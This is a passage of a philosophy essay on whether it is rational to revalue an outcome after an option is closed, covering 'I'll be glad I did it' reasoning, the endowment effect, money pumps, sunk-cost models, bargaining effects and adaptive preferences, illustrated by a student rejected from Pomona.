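People often make decisions by imagining how they will look back on them. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, describes deciding whether to work on her paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl who should obviously wait to have a baby could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and be glad she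 did.

Harman thinks the mother can accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a different child just as much, and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. Love need not have warped her judgement. Harman thinks the preference is reasonable in itself, and not just good for the mother to have, unlike John Doe's belief that he would recover, which was useful to him but went against his evidence.

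In Harman's view, the girl's mistake is to rely on what Harman calls "Reflection for Desires", the principle that you should prefer something now if you can reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later, when you will be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and at fourteen the girl doesn't yet love the child.

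The girl would be glad whatever she did, since if she waited she would love a later child. But that isn't the only problem with her reasoning, because people who expect to be glad either way tend to say that they can't go wrong, and she clearly can. It also doesn't help to ask which choice would make her *more* glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be far more intensely glad of a fifth child than of having sensibly stopped at four, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about having been prudent.

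Harman's most controversial case concerns parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, deafness will shape their son's character and friendships, and they will love the adult he becomes. Harman thinks they could then reasonably be glad that he never had the implant, even though she believes the implant would have been better for everyone concerned. Many deaf advocates reject that belief, but Harman's objection to refusing the implant on the basis of this future gladness doesn't depend on it. Her objection is that when the parents have to decide, their son hasn't yet become the person they will love.

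Future gladness about a choice can still be good evidence that it is the better option. Harman would be glad to have worked on the paper because working on it really was better, which is also why she should have done it. Gladness is a poor guide when it comes from love, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. This makes it more informative about toasters than about children, because an owner who is pleased with her toaster a month from now is probably pleased because it makes good toast.

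On Harman's analysis, the graduate can reasonably be relieved that he didn't go to Pomona, because he would never have met his friends if he had. He doesn't need to believe anything about how happy he would have been in California. But this doesn't justify the relief Dorst felt within weeks of his rejection, because he hadn't yet made any friends at WashU and would have had the same brother wherever he went.

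He couldn't use the graduate's reasons in advance, even though he was certain to go. Harman imagines that a terrible experience will happen to her later this year, teach her valuable lessons and change her character. Afterwards she may reasonably prefer that it happened, but it can be unreasonable for her to prefer this beforehand.

### What else you have to be glad about

Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, argues that loving someone commits people to being glad about much more than that person's existence, through a process he calls the "affirmation dynamic". To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer that it had not been otherwise. A young mother who affirms her child is committed to affirming her decision to conceive, because the child wouldn't have existed without it. Wallace agrees with Harman that this doesn't justify the decision. He says the same about Bernard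 Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti and, having succeeded, can't bring himself to wish he had stayed.

The commitment extends to events that nobody in the story chose. Suppose your husband's ancestors met while fleeing a famine. If you affirm his existence, you seem committed to affirming the famine. The people who rewrote their desires to want everything they couldn't change ended up glad about every massacre in history. Wallace thinks ordinary love might commit us to affirming some of the same events. He regards this as absurd, because a famine doesn't deserve to be affirmed, but he doesn't think the absurdity makes the love unreasonable.

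Being glad of something only conditionally may offer a way out. People can be glad they took an umbrella, given that it rained, without having a view about whether it should have rained. They can be glad that firefighters rescued someone without being glad of the fire. Perhaps you could be glad of your husband in the same way, given that there was a famine. Wallace admits that he has no argument against taking this attitude to everything, but he finds it humanly unrealistic, since the people we love aren't like fine buildings we admire from a distance. He also accepts that the young mother can wish she had had the same child later in life. But that wasn't a realistic option, so he thinks she still has to take a view of the choice she actually faced.

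Wallace is probably right about how most parents feel. But if conditional gladness is coherent, as he admits, people can love someone wholeheartedly without being rationally required to endorse everything that led to that person's existence. The graduate can be glad of his friends, given that he went to WashU, and still think Pomona should have admitted him.

The pressure to approve of how a thing came about is weaker still when people value the thing without being deeply attached to it. Wallace thinks we can value Venice or Newton's science and remain deeply ambivalent about the history that produced them. Someone can certainly like their toaster without approving of conditions in the factory that made it.

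### Reasons from commitment

People can make a commitment much faster than they can build up a history. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and elsewhere that commitments can create reasons when two options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Suppose a woman is choosing between careers in law and philosophy, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But the extra money usually wouldn't settle the matter, so the careers aren't equal. Chang thinks that the reasons the woman finds in the world don't settle the choice either, but that the woman can give herself a new reason to pursue law by putting her will behind it.

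Unlike Cohen's personal value, commitment could give someone reasons immediately. If a couple could adopt either of two children and committed themselves to one, they would have special reasons to care for that child before they had spent a day with him. A student who thought WashU and Pomona were on a par could commit himself to WashU in May, which would give him a reason to put down roots there rather than reapply to Pomona. Someone could also commit herself to a toaster that was on a par with a coffee-maker, though it is unclear why she would.

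Chang holds that commitment can create reasons only between options that are on a par. Without this restriction, people could make it worthwhile to count blades of grass just by resolving to do it, even though there is nearly always something better to do. But the restriction also means that commitment can't give a student reasons to favor WashU over Pomona if Pomona was the better option for him. At most, he could commit to one way of living at WashU over another that was on a par with it, such as joining a small club rather than a large one. That commitment would give him a reason to act and care in certain ways, but no evidence that WashU is the better college.

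### The price of a mug

Ownership seems to affect how much people value a thing, even without any history or commitment. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler describe giving mugs to some students and asking how much money they would accept for them. The median answer was $7.12. Students without mugs would pay only $2.87 for one. A third group could choose to receive either a mug or money, and the median student preferred the money if it was more than $3.12.

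The owners and the third group faced the same choice, since everyone would leave with either a mug or some cash. Yet the owners wanted more than twice as much cash. This is the endowment effect, in which merely owning something raises the price people demand for it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain.

Personal value can't justify the prices the owners asked, because they had only just received their mugs. The woman with the wedding dress could explain why no other dress would do, but a student who refused to exchange her new mug for an identical one plus a dollar could give no such reason.

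The owners may not have liked their mugs more. In a related experiment by George Loewenstein and Kahneman, 56 per cent of students who already had a pen preferred it to two chocolate bars, compared with 24 per cent of students who didn't have one. But the owners didn't rate the pen as more attractive than the other students did. They may just have been reluctant to give it up, which is different from the appreciation that Dorst recommends. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that the gap in prices for mugs disappeared when they gave people thorough training and practice in the pricing procedure. So if someone asks a high price for a toaster she got this morning, that is only weak evidence that she has come to value it more, and it doesn't show that she has any reason to.

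### Before there is any history

In April, the student's attachments may favour Pomona. Nebel points out that people can remain attached to something they have lost and not yet be attached to its replacement. Quigley thinks people can even become attached to things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing a dream house, it seems disrespectful to build them a different one, even if it is slightly better and they would eventually prefer it. A student who has spent years imagining his life in California might be attached to it in the same way. If so, a period of grief would be as reasonable as Dorst's quick recovery.

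Quigley's best argument for revaluing at once comes from Cohen's further idea that we should accept some things as given. People who are always ready to exchange their home or their spouse for a slightly better one will probably be unhappy, even if most of their exchanges succeed. So it is good to be disposed to accept some of what one has. One can do this from the first day, because the disposition doesn't depend on what the thing is or how long one has had it. But much of the benefit comes from not making comparisons, and a student who checks every week whether WashU has overtaken Pomona hasn't accepted Pomona.

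This supports being the kind of person who settles in, though mostly for Dorst's original reason, that such people are happier. Some philosophers might see acceptance as a virtue in its own right. Neither reason is a new fact about WashU, and neither makes it reasonable for an eighteen-year-old to be as attached to the place in May as a graduate is. But he does have good reason to arrive willing to like it, since that makes him more likely to form the friendships that could justify a stronger attachment.

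## What can a readiness to revalue cost?

Someone who easily comes to like what they have may be easy to exploit. Dorst accepts that people whose values change predictably are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that are certain to leave a person worse off. His first example was buying something from a person for $1, then selling it back for $2 once they valued it more. As he noticed, this didn't quite work, because people have no particular reason to grow fonder of something they have just sold.

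One of his readers found a better version. Suppose a woman buys a second-hand toaster for $1 when it is worth $1.50 to her. A trader immediately offers to buy it for $2 in a month and lets her keep it until then. She signs, because $2 is more than $1.50. A month later she has come to value the toaster at $3. She hands it over for $2, as agreed, and then buys it back for $3, so she has paid $2 for it overall instead of $1.

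The trader profits only because she doesn't see the change coming. If she knew that she would value the toaster at $3 in a month, she would know that she would buy it back. She would then end up with the toaster either way, $2 poorer if she signed and $1 poorer if she refused. She can see that she should refuse without deciding whether her earlier or later values count, since paying less for the same toaster is better by both. By her present values, selling it and not buying it back would be better still, but she can't rely on her later self to go along with that. Dorst's reader concluded that the mistake is epistemic, because it is a failure to anticipate the change.

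The amount the trader can take is also limited. He has to offer at least what the toaster is worth to her when she signs, and he can't charge more than it is worth to her when she buys it back. So however often they repeat the trade, she can't lose more than the total rise in her valuation. If her valuation rises from $1.50 to $3 and stops there, she can lose at most $1.50. Someone with circular preferences, who would always pay a little to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the apple, could keep losing money forever.

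The woman also goes slightly beyond what Dorst recommends. Once she has agreed to sell the toaster, it is no longer settled that she will keep it, so his argument gives her no reason to grow fonder of it. The trade works on people who grow fond of things automatically.

Dorst himself replies that money pumps hardly matter, because almost nobody will ever meet such a trader. He is right about this exact trade, but businesses can profit from unforeseen changes of value in more ordinary ways. A gym might offer a free month to people who would never pay $30 for one, expecting some of them to stay. Nagler (2023), in *Thoughts matter*, presents an economic model in which people put effort into liking things more and foresee the results. But he notes evidence that people with trial memberships may not foresee how much more they will want to belong after the trial. A woman who stays at the gym hasn't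 fallen for a money pump, since she gets a membership she now values, though she might have turned down the free month if she had known what it would lead to. Foresight is a better defence than the rarity of such traders, because it also helps against offers like the gym's.

### Driving through a snowstorm

People can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit them. A sunk cost is one that a person can't recover whatever they do next, and economics textbooks advise ignoring such costs. In an example that goes back to Richard Thaler, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Bob would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free, but he goes because he paid for it.

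Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, explain this as a side effect of revaluing. In their theory, a person makes a first choice, $a_1$, then learns something about the world, $s$, and then makes a second choice, $a_2$. For Bob, these are whether to buy the ticket, what the weather is like, and whether to go. When he makes the second choice, he also picks a set of values, *v*, by which to look back on what he has done. He picks $a_2$ and *v* together to maximise

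$$(1-\gamma)\,u(a_1,a_2,s)\;+\;\gamma\Big[\,v(a_1,a_2,s)-\max_{\hat a_1,\hat a_2} v(\hat a_1,\hat a_2,s)\Big]$$

Here *u* is his "material utility", which measures how good the result is by his real values. The part in square brackets compares what he did with the best he could have done, given what he now knows and judged by the values he has adopted. It is 0 if he could not have done better by that standard, and negative if he could. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on justifying himself. Eyster and colleagues call the values he can adopt "rationales".

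Suppose the game is really worth 180 to Bob, the drive through the snow is worth −200, and each dollar he spends is worth −1. Staying at home gives him −100, the price of the ticket, and going gives him 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. The rationales available to him differ only in the value they assign to the game, which can be anything from 0 to 400.

| | Material utility | What he tells himself the game is worth | Part in brackets | Total |
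|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −100 | 300 or less | −100 | −100 |
| Go to the game | −120 | 300 or more | 0 | −120(1 − γ) |

If Bob stays at home, he has to conclude that he should never have bought the ticket. But if he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth 300, then buying the ticket and driving through the snow was no worse than doing neither. If γ is the weight he puts on justifying himself, going scores −120(1 − γ) and staying scores −100, so he goes if γ is greater than 1/6. For example, if γ is 1/2, going scores −60.

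If the ticket is free, Bob has nothing to justify. He stays at home, because he can later judge that choice by his real values and find no mistake. He also stays at home if he gets the ticket free but loses $100 to an unusually high utility bill. He is then as much out of pocket as when he bought the ticket, but he didn't choose the expense.

The effect also disappears if the loss is purely financial. Suppose Bob pays $100 for a financial option that he can use only on the day of the game. Using it brings in $180 in good weather and loses $20 in a snowstorm. If it snows, he is down $100 if he lets the option lapse and $120 if he uses it, the same numbers as before. But he can't convince himself that losing $120 is better than losing $100, so he lets it lapse. Eyster and colleagues suggest limiting the rationales to values that some people would act on if they knew all the facts. Some fans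 would pay $100 for a game they knew they would have to drive through a snowstorm to see, but nobody would pay $100 to eat the ticket.

A person who could become indifferent to everything would avoid the effect. Eyster and colleagues call this the "stoic" rationale. If Bob could look back and regard every course of action as equally good, the part in brackets would be 0 whatever he did. He would gain nothing by driving to the game, so he would follow his real preference for a warm evening. The trouble arises because Bob can revalue only some things. He can exaggerate how much he likes basketball, but he can't stop minding about the $100.

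### What Bob got wrong

Listening to the soundtrack made Dorst's evening at the musical better, but Bob's enthusiasm only makes the ticket look like a better purchase, since in the model the game is still worth 180. If getting excited in the car raised his actual enjoyment above 200, he would be right to go. He has also revalued the wrong thing, because the $100 was already spent but he could still choose how to spend his evening.

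People can make the opposite mistake too. Eyster and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, people who did too much or too little at first will later err in the same direction. Suppose Bob turned down the $100 ticket, the weather is perfect, and a friend offers him a spare ticket for $150. Buying it would leave him 30 better off. But then he would have to admit that he should have bought the first one, and by any values he could adopt he would be at least 50 short of the best he could have done. If he stays at home and decides that basketball is worth no more than 100 to him, then by those values he has made no mistake. Buying the ticket scores 30(1 − γ) − 50γ and staying at home scores 0, so he stays at home if γ is greater than 3/8.

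The best evidence for the theory comes from studies that compare people who made the original decision with people who didn't. Eyster and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen, in which sunk costs affected later investments much more when people had made the first investment themselves. In another 2021 study, Guenzel looked at companies whose purchases of other companies had cost more than expected, for reasons outside their control. The higher the cost, the less willing they were to sell what they had bought, but this effect was much weaker if the chief executive who had made the purchase had since left. That is hard to explain if people simply dislike waste, since the money is equally wasted whoever spent it. But several studies have found no effect of sunk costs at all, so we should not expect everyone to behave like Bob.

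The stakes can be far higher than those of a basketball game. In 1978 a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army was asked whether the years of violence had been worth it. He replied that the group had achieved virtually nothing, but that it couldn't give up, because that would mean admitting that its dead had died for nothing.

The student bound for WashU has less to justify than Bob, because Pomona rejected him and going elsewhere wasn't his mistake. But suppose he is unhappy at WashU by the end of his first year and could transfer. He did choose to accept the place, and he has paid a year's fees. If he now finds new things to like about WashU, he should ask whether he would also have found them if the first year had been free.

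### Wanting a good story

The philosopher Ryan Doody thinks people like Bob may have a good reason to go. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, he describes someone who bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago and would now rather stay in. If she had found the ticket in the street, she would stay in without hesitation.

Doody says that a person suffers "diachronic misfortune" if they end up with something worse, by their own standards, than they could have had by choosing differently earlier. This need not involve any irrationality, since it happens to everyone who loses a sensible bet, but it can look bad. Staying in would make it obvious that the woman had either misjudged how she would feel or changed her mind, while going would hide this. Doody thinks people feel pressure to honour sunk costs when carrying on, unlike giving up, would let them tell a plausible story in which nothing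 went wrong.

Doody supports this with cases in which people have lost money but feel no such pressure. In one, a woman asks the clerk at an opera ticket booth to change a $1,000 bill, and the clerk accidentally gives her nine $100 bills and an opera ticket. Like the first woman, she has lost $100 and gained a ticket, but she never chose to buy it, so staying home would not reflect on her judgement. In another, a camper rents an expensive raincoat and the weather turns out fine. Wearing it anyway would only show others that his gamble on the weather had failed, though Doody adds that this might be different if his fellow campers were raincoat enthusiasts.

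This doesn't yet explain why anyone should care about having such a story. Doody argues that people depend on cooperating with each other and prefer partners who are predictable and don't often lose bets. Over time, people have therefore come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. He compares this with liking sweet things. We probably evolved to like them because sugar provides energy, but it isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener that doesn't. Someone who wants a flattering story has a reason to go to the opera, and it can be rational to act on that reason as long as nothing outweighs it.

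This makes honouring sunk costs much easier to understand, but it is less clear how often it makes doing so wise. Going to the game leaves Bob 20 worse off, so he would need to value the story at more than 20. Staying at home can also make a good story, since many of his friends might admire someone who can write off $100 and spend the evening by the fire. The desire for a good story may be natural, but a natural liking for sweetness is a poor reason to eat a whole cake. The leader who kept fighting so that the dead would not have died for nothing was also protecting a story, and more people died as a result.

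A change of values can spoil a person's story as well as protect it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, imagines a game show with two boxes, one holding a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. The player puts a $50 voucher in whichever box she likes, then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there. A moment later she prefers skiing, so she takes the other box and loses the $50. Her first choice was sensible as long as she thought she was more likely than not to keep preferring the beach, and her second gave her the holiday she wanted, but together the two choices look foolish.

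In a second show, she doesn't know which box contains the holiday she prefers. She puts the voucher in the box that has a five in six chance of containing it, but the holiday turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that one. She has again given up $50, but nobody would call her irrational. Doody thinks we judge the first player more harshly because she could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday. He also points out that people whose preferences shift unexpectedly are hard to predict, and therefore hard to work with.

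Doody allows that predictable changes, such as those that come with growing up, needn't make people harder to cooperate with. A student who grows fonder of the college he is attending should therefore mostly escape this criticism, because everyone expects him to. The criticism applies more to a friend who is excited by every new plan and forgets last week's.

### Outcomes that only seem settled

Dorst was on Northwestern's waiting list that April, so he might still have gone there. But a student who has fallen in love with WashU by May might not bother to tell Northwestern that he is still interested. Similarly, someone who has come to terms with a bad knee may never ask whether a surgeon could repair it.

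A simple rule takes account of this. Let *g* be the gain from revaluing, *c* the effort, *q* the chance that revaluing will make you miss a better option, and *d* how much more that option would be worth than what you have now. Revalue if

$$g - c > q\,d$$

Suppose a woman has a dull job that is worth 6 to her. She could come to like it, which would raise its worth to 9 but take an effort of 1, for a net gain of 2. If she is content, though, she will stop looking for a better job, which would be worth 16, or 10 more than her present job is worth now. She should therefore revalue only if the chance that she would miss the better job by not looking is below 20 per cent. If the better job were worth only 4 more, she could accept any chance up to 50 per cent.

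Her third option is to find out whether there is a better job before deciding how to feel about this one. The table shows the expected value of each plan for two chances that the better job exists, assuming that looking itself has no downside and will give her a definite answer.

| | 10 per cent chance | 30 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Come to like her job now | 8 | 8 |
| Stay dissatisfied and take the better job if it appears | 7 | 9 |
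| Find out first, then take the better job or come to like this one | 8.8 | 10.4 |

Finding out first is her best plan in both cases, as long as she gives up no more than 0.8 to do it if the chance is 10 per cent, or 1.4 if it is 30 per cent. So a person who is about to make peace with something should usually check first, for example with a few phone calls.

The rule is only approximate, because being content doesn't always stop people from noticing something better. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a better job, and she would take it half the time even after coming to like her present one, her chance of missing it is 15 per cent, so under the rule she should revalue. Revaluing is in fact better, but only slightly, with an expected value of 9.05 compared with 9 for staying dissatisfied. The difference is small because she will sometimes put effort into liking a job that she then leaves.

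The safest measure of both jobs is how much she would enjoy them, because the better job then keeps its extra 10 even if she stops wanting it.

Waiting has a drawback too. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students liked their prints less when they could still swap them, so someone who keeps every option open may never settle into anything. The student could write to Northwestern, set a date in June after which he will stop waiting, and put off becoming attached to WashU until then. This gives him most of the benefit of both plans, provided he doesn't keep postponing the date.

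### Trying less hard

The drawbacks described so far arise after a person has got something. But someone who knows they will make the best of whatever happens may also behave differently beforehand, for example by putting less effort into getting what they want.

Suppose that in the autumn, before he applies anywhere, the student values Pomona at 8 and WashU at 6. Rewriting his essays would raise his chance of getting into Pomona from 30 to 50 per cent, but would take effort that outweighs any gain below 0.3. If Pomona rejects him, he will go to WashU. The extra 20 per cent chance of a college that is better by 2 is worth 0.4, so he should rewrite the essays. But if he knows that after a rejection he would come to value WashU more, making it worth 7 after subtracting the effort of revaluing it, the extra chance is worth only 0.2 and he should leave the essays as they are.

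This isn't necessarily a loss. If WashU really would be worth 7 to him, his expected value without rewriting is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.3. A student who rewrote his essays but could never come to value WashU more would have an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 = 6.7. The adaptable student is less likely to go to Pomona, but he would lose less if Pomona rejected him, and he avoids the work of rewriting.

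He does lose out if he is wrong about how well he will adapt. If he leaves the essays alone and WashU turns out to be worth only 6, his expected value was really 6.6, and he should have done the work. He also loses out if he cares about going to Pomona for reasons other than enjoyment. And if he would grow just as fond of Pomona as of WashU, the gap between them will still be 2, so his adaptability doesn't justify a weak application.

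Thinking less of what one was aiming for is more dangerous. Oxoby's *Attitudes and Allocations* gives an economic model in which people choose which characteristics to seek status from, partly to reduce their own discomfort. Someone who is losing the competition for money might decide that money isn't what earns respect. In the model, the people who would benefit most from extra income are often the first to stop being motivated by it. Oxoby's *Cognitive dissonance, status and growth of the underclass* (2004) uses a similar model to explain how a group could form in which the respect of other members counteracts the incentive of higher wages.

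These models describe a real trap, though they show only how it could happen, not how often it does. If someone with little chance of a better income stops wanting one, they will probably stop trying to get one, and their own behaviour will then rule out an income that had only seemed out of reach. The student would be in a similar position if he decided in the autumn that Pomona was overrated, so that a rejection wouldn't hurt.

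### Worse offers

Other people may also treat someone worse if they know that person will adjust. A parent might give the smaller of two bedrooms to the child who never minds for long. In a negotiation, though, revaluing can help or hurt a person, depending on what they revalue.

Suppose a guitar is worth $40 to the man who owns it and $100 to a woman who wants to buy it. Any price between those figures would suit them both, and they agree on the midpoint, $70. If he had grown fonder of the guitar before they bargained, so that it was worth $60 to him, the midpoint would have been $80. By his original valuation, he would have gained $40 from the sale instead of $30.

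Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005), in *Learning to like what you have*, use this advantage to explain the endowment effect, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found when they gave students mugs. The paper shows that, for a general class of evolutionary processes, some tendency to overvalue one's own possessions survives in the long run because it improves one's bargaining position when two people trade. This advantage must have a limit, though. If the man won't take less than $110, he and the woman can't trade, and he keeps a guitar he would once have happily sold for $50.

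Now suppose he still values the guitar at $40, but the woman comes to love everything she buys, and both expect her to get $140 worth of enjoyment from it once she owns it. The halfway price is now $90. She pays $20 more than before, but if the extra enjoyment is real she still does better, gaining $50 instead of $30. But if the man can name his price and refuse to haggle, he can charge her nearly $140, so that her talent for enjoying things benefits him instead of her. Or he could keep the price at $70 and sell her a worse guitar, worth only $60 to another buyer but $100 to her once she had grown fond of it.

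Foresight protected the woman with the toaster, but it doesn't help this buyer. She is willing to pay more than $100 for the guitar because she correctly expects to grow fond of it. If she didn't expect that, she would refuse to pay more than $100, whatever the seller knew about her.

Nagler (2021), in *Loving What You Get*, studies competing firms whose customers can make an effort to like a product more while deciding what to buy. Each customer starts out closer in taste to one of two products. If the effort is easiest for people who already have a clear favourite, prices rise, because these people become more devoted to their favourite and less likely to switch when it gets more expensive. If it is easiest for people with only a weak initial preference, prices fall, because people who could come to like either product tend to buy the cheaper one. When every customer buys something, making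 tastes easier to adjust always increases the total benefit to firms and customers combined. But firms may take so much of that benefit through higher prices that customers end up worse off, even though they like what they buy more than before.

So the formal work gives some support to the worry about worse offers. Adaptable people do badly when they have no alternative and the other side can set the terms, but when there is competition, being easy to please can get them a better deal.

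The other side also has to know, or guess, a person's attitude. A woman who wants a pay rise is in a stronger position if she would be happy to leave than if she has learned to love her job on its present pay. She can say that she would be happy to leave, but as *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) points out, someone who can't check whether a person's alternatives have improved has little reason to respond to the claim that they have. By the same reasoning, a stranger can't take advantage of her contentment if he can't see it, though her employer of ten years and her family probably can see it.

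People can also revalue too early, while they are still negotiating. *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations* mentions auction bidders who become so committed to winning that they bid more than they originally thought the item was worth. They have started to treat it as theirs when it isn't. A student may be making the same mistake if he spends April picturing himself at a college that has accepted him but hasn't yet told him how much financial aid he will get.

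*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that bargainers can still expect to benefit from working out more precisely what they value. Suppose the student and his roommate have a box of oranges and agree to take half each. They then realise that the student only wants the juice, while his roommate only wants the peel for baking. The student can have all the juice and his roommate all the peel, so each gets twice as much of what he wants. Bargainers gain most when their wants differ this much, and gain less the more similar their wants are.

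Both of them had to want something in particular for this to work. If the student had said he would be happy with whatever he got, his roommate would have had no reason to offer him all the juice, or even half the oranges. When they rent a flat together, he would do well to agree on the bedrooms and the rent first, and come to love the smaller room only if he gets it.

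## Is it still rational when the option was unfairly limited?

Suppose Pomona had turned the student down because of his religion. Dorst's argument would still apply, because none of its premises concerns why an option is closed. The student would still be going to WashU, and his four years there would still go better if he came to like it. But it would be galling if Pomona's admissions office concluded from his happiness that it had done him no wrong.

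Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of adaptive preferences, which people form or change in response to the options they have. The term comes from Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them sour. The French poet La Fontaine ended his version by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Elster was more interested in who gets the grapes. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, nothing seems to be lost by keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify giving them to someone else.

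Elster objects to only some of the ways people adjust to their circumstances. He contrasts the fox with people who engage in "character planning", which means recognising that their options are limited and deliberately shaping their wants to fit, as the Stoics recommended. His chapter opens with a remark by the economist Kolm that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had given up his desire without fooling himself about the grapes.

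It is harder to say exactly what separates sour grapes from character planning. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three tests in Elster's book and rejects them all. Elster calls sour grapes a "purely causal process", but a deliberate effort to like something also works through causes. He says that it happens "behind the back" of the person, but so do most desires, such as wanting dinner. He also says that drives produce sour grapes, while character planning starts from meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.

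The test based on meta-preferences looks the most promising, but it has trouble with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has grown up believing that wives should be obedient. She hates washing the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient feelings and unconsciously suppresses them. Her meta-preference has changed what she wants, yet she hardly seems freer.

Colburn's own test is whether the explanation for a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox fails because, if he realised that he thought the grapes were sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would have to admit that he didn't know how they tasted. The student can pass, because he can know that he set out to like WashU after Pomona rejected him and still like it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with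 preferences that have hidden explanations. That may be right for simple tastes. If a man likes jazz because of a childhood friend he has forgotten, it isn't obvious that he should stop listening to it. A hidden explanation is more worrying for a judgement like the fox's, which is supposed to rest on evidence.

### Whether the new preference fits the old ones

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning differs from sour grapes because it results in a coherent set of preferences. In Colburn's summary, someone with sour grapes changes their preference between two particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable, while someone who plans their character can also adjust the reasons behind the preference.

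The student who preferred Pomona in April did so because he cared much more about freedom than about being close to his family. Suppose he now ranks WashU first but still puts freedom first in every other decision, including where to spend his holidays and where to look for work. His ranking of the two colleges is then an exception that nothing else he cares about explains. If he has come to care more about being close to his family in general, the new ranking fits his other preferences.

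The philosopher David Zimmerman objected that this focus on the content of people's preferences misses some kinds of sour grapes. A fox who decided that *all* red grapes were sour would be consistent, but he would still be fooling himself. Coherence can also count in favour of adapting. *The Desire Machine* lists not desiring what you know to be impossible among the usual requirements of coherence. The student who still longs for Pomona falls short of that standard.

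*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) takes the stricter view that even a consistent change of weights can be a mistake. Suppose a woman cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than its interior because she has a long commute. If the efficient car turns out to be unavailable, her commute is still long, so she has no reason to care less about fuel efficiency. Similarly, a rejection letter gives the student no reason to care less about freedom. He may stop pursuing Pomona because of the letter, but he shouldn't change his mind about what makes a college good.

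This is convincing about the car, because the woman wants fuel efficiency for the sake of another goal, and that goal hasn't changed. It is less convincing if the student values freedom and family for their own sakes. MacIntosh found no rule against changing a basic preference when the change is useful. So the objection counts against a student who now *judges* freedom to be less important because he can't have it, but not clearly against one who now simply wants it less.

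A student who visits St. Louis in order to like it is planning his character in Elster's sense, because he knowingly acts on a wish to be content. Dorst's own change of heart mostly happened to him, which makes it more like the fox's. His relief about Pomona also fits Elster's observation that sour grapes usually involve devaluing what is out of reach, often more than necessary, while character planning usually involves valuing what is available more highly.

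Bovens's test can give the opposite results. If a student deliberately trained himself to prefer WashU but left his other values unchanged, his preference would be planned but incoherent with them. Dorst didn't train himself this way, but his new preference may have fitted his other values quite well, because he already cared about his brother and the motorcycle.

The line between planned and unplanned change is also blurry. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), points out that people who burn old photographs, or tell themselves to make the best of things, are consciously shaping what they want, though much less thoroughly than the Stoics did. Breakey thinks it matters more whether people change their preferences to fit reality, which he calls "Hellenistic adaptation" after the Stoics and Epicureans, or change their picture of reality to fit their preferences,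 as the fox did.

Some people do neither. They still want the thing but hide this by dwelling on its faults. Breakey thinks such people quickly drop their dislike if the thing becomes available. If Pomona offered the student a place in June, and he immediately forgot everything he had said against it, he probably never stopped wanting to go.

### Contentment with very little

The student has a good college to go to. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have much less, such as a beggar without hope or a housewife whose husband dominates her. Such people may learn to expect little and come to say they are content. A government that judges how well off people are by their satisfaction may then conclude that these people need no help.

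The simplest desire theory of well-being, on which all that matters is satisfying the desires people have now, can have bad results. Suppose a woman once wanted an education with a strength of 8, but gave up hope and now wants it with a strength of 1. Her rich neighbour wants a second car with a strength of 5. On this theory, the neighbour's car comes first, and the woman's claim to an education weakens the longer she goes without one.

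In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes that governments instead secure certain "central human capabilities", things that everyone should be able to do or be. She accepts that women haven't always wanted everything on her list, and that some adaptation is healthy. For example, adults are better off for having given up a childhood wish to fly, and a very short child may be happier without the ambition to be the world's best basketball player.

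One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women just had to put up with. Breakey argues that this isn't an adaptive preference, because she never came to prefer being abused. She was resigned to it, either because she had learned that nothing she did would help or because other people had taught her that her happiness didn't matter.

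This distinction also limits what we can recommend on the basis of Dorst's argument. Someone who has revalued their situation enjoys it more, but someone who is merely resigned to it is still unhappy and has stopped trying to change it. The two can look alike from outside, since neither complains.

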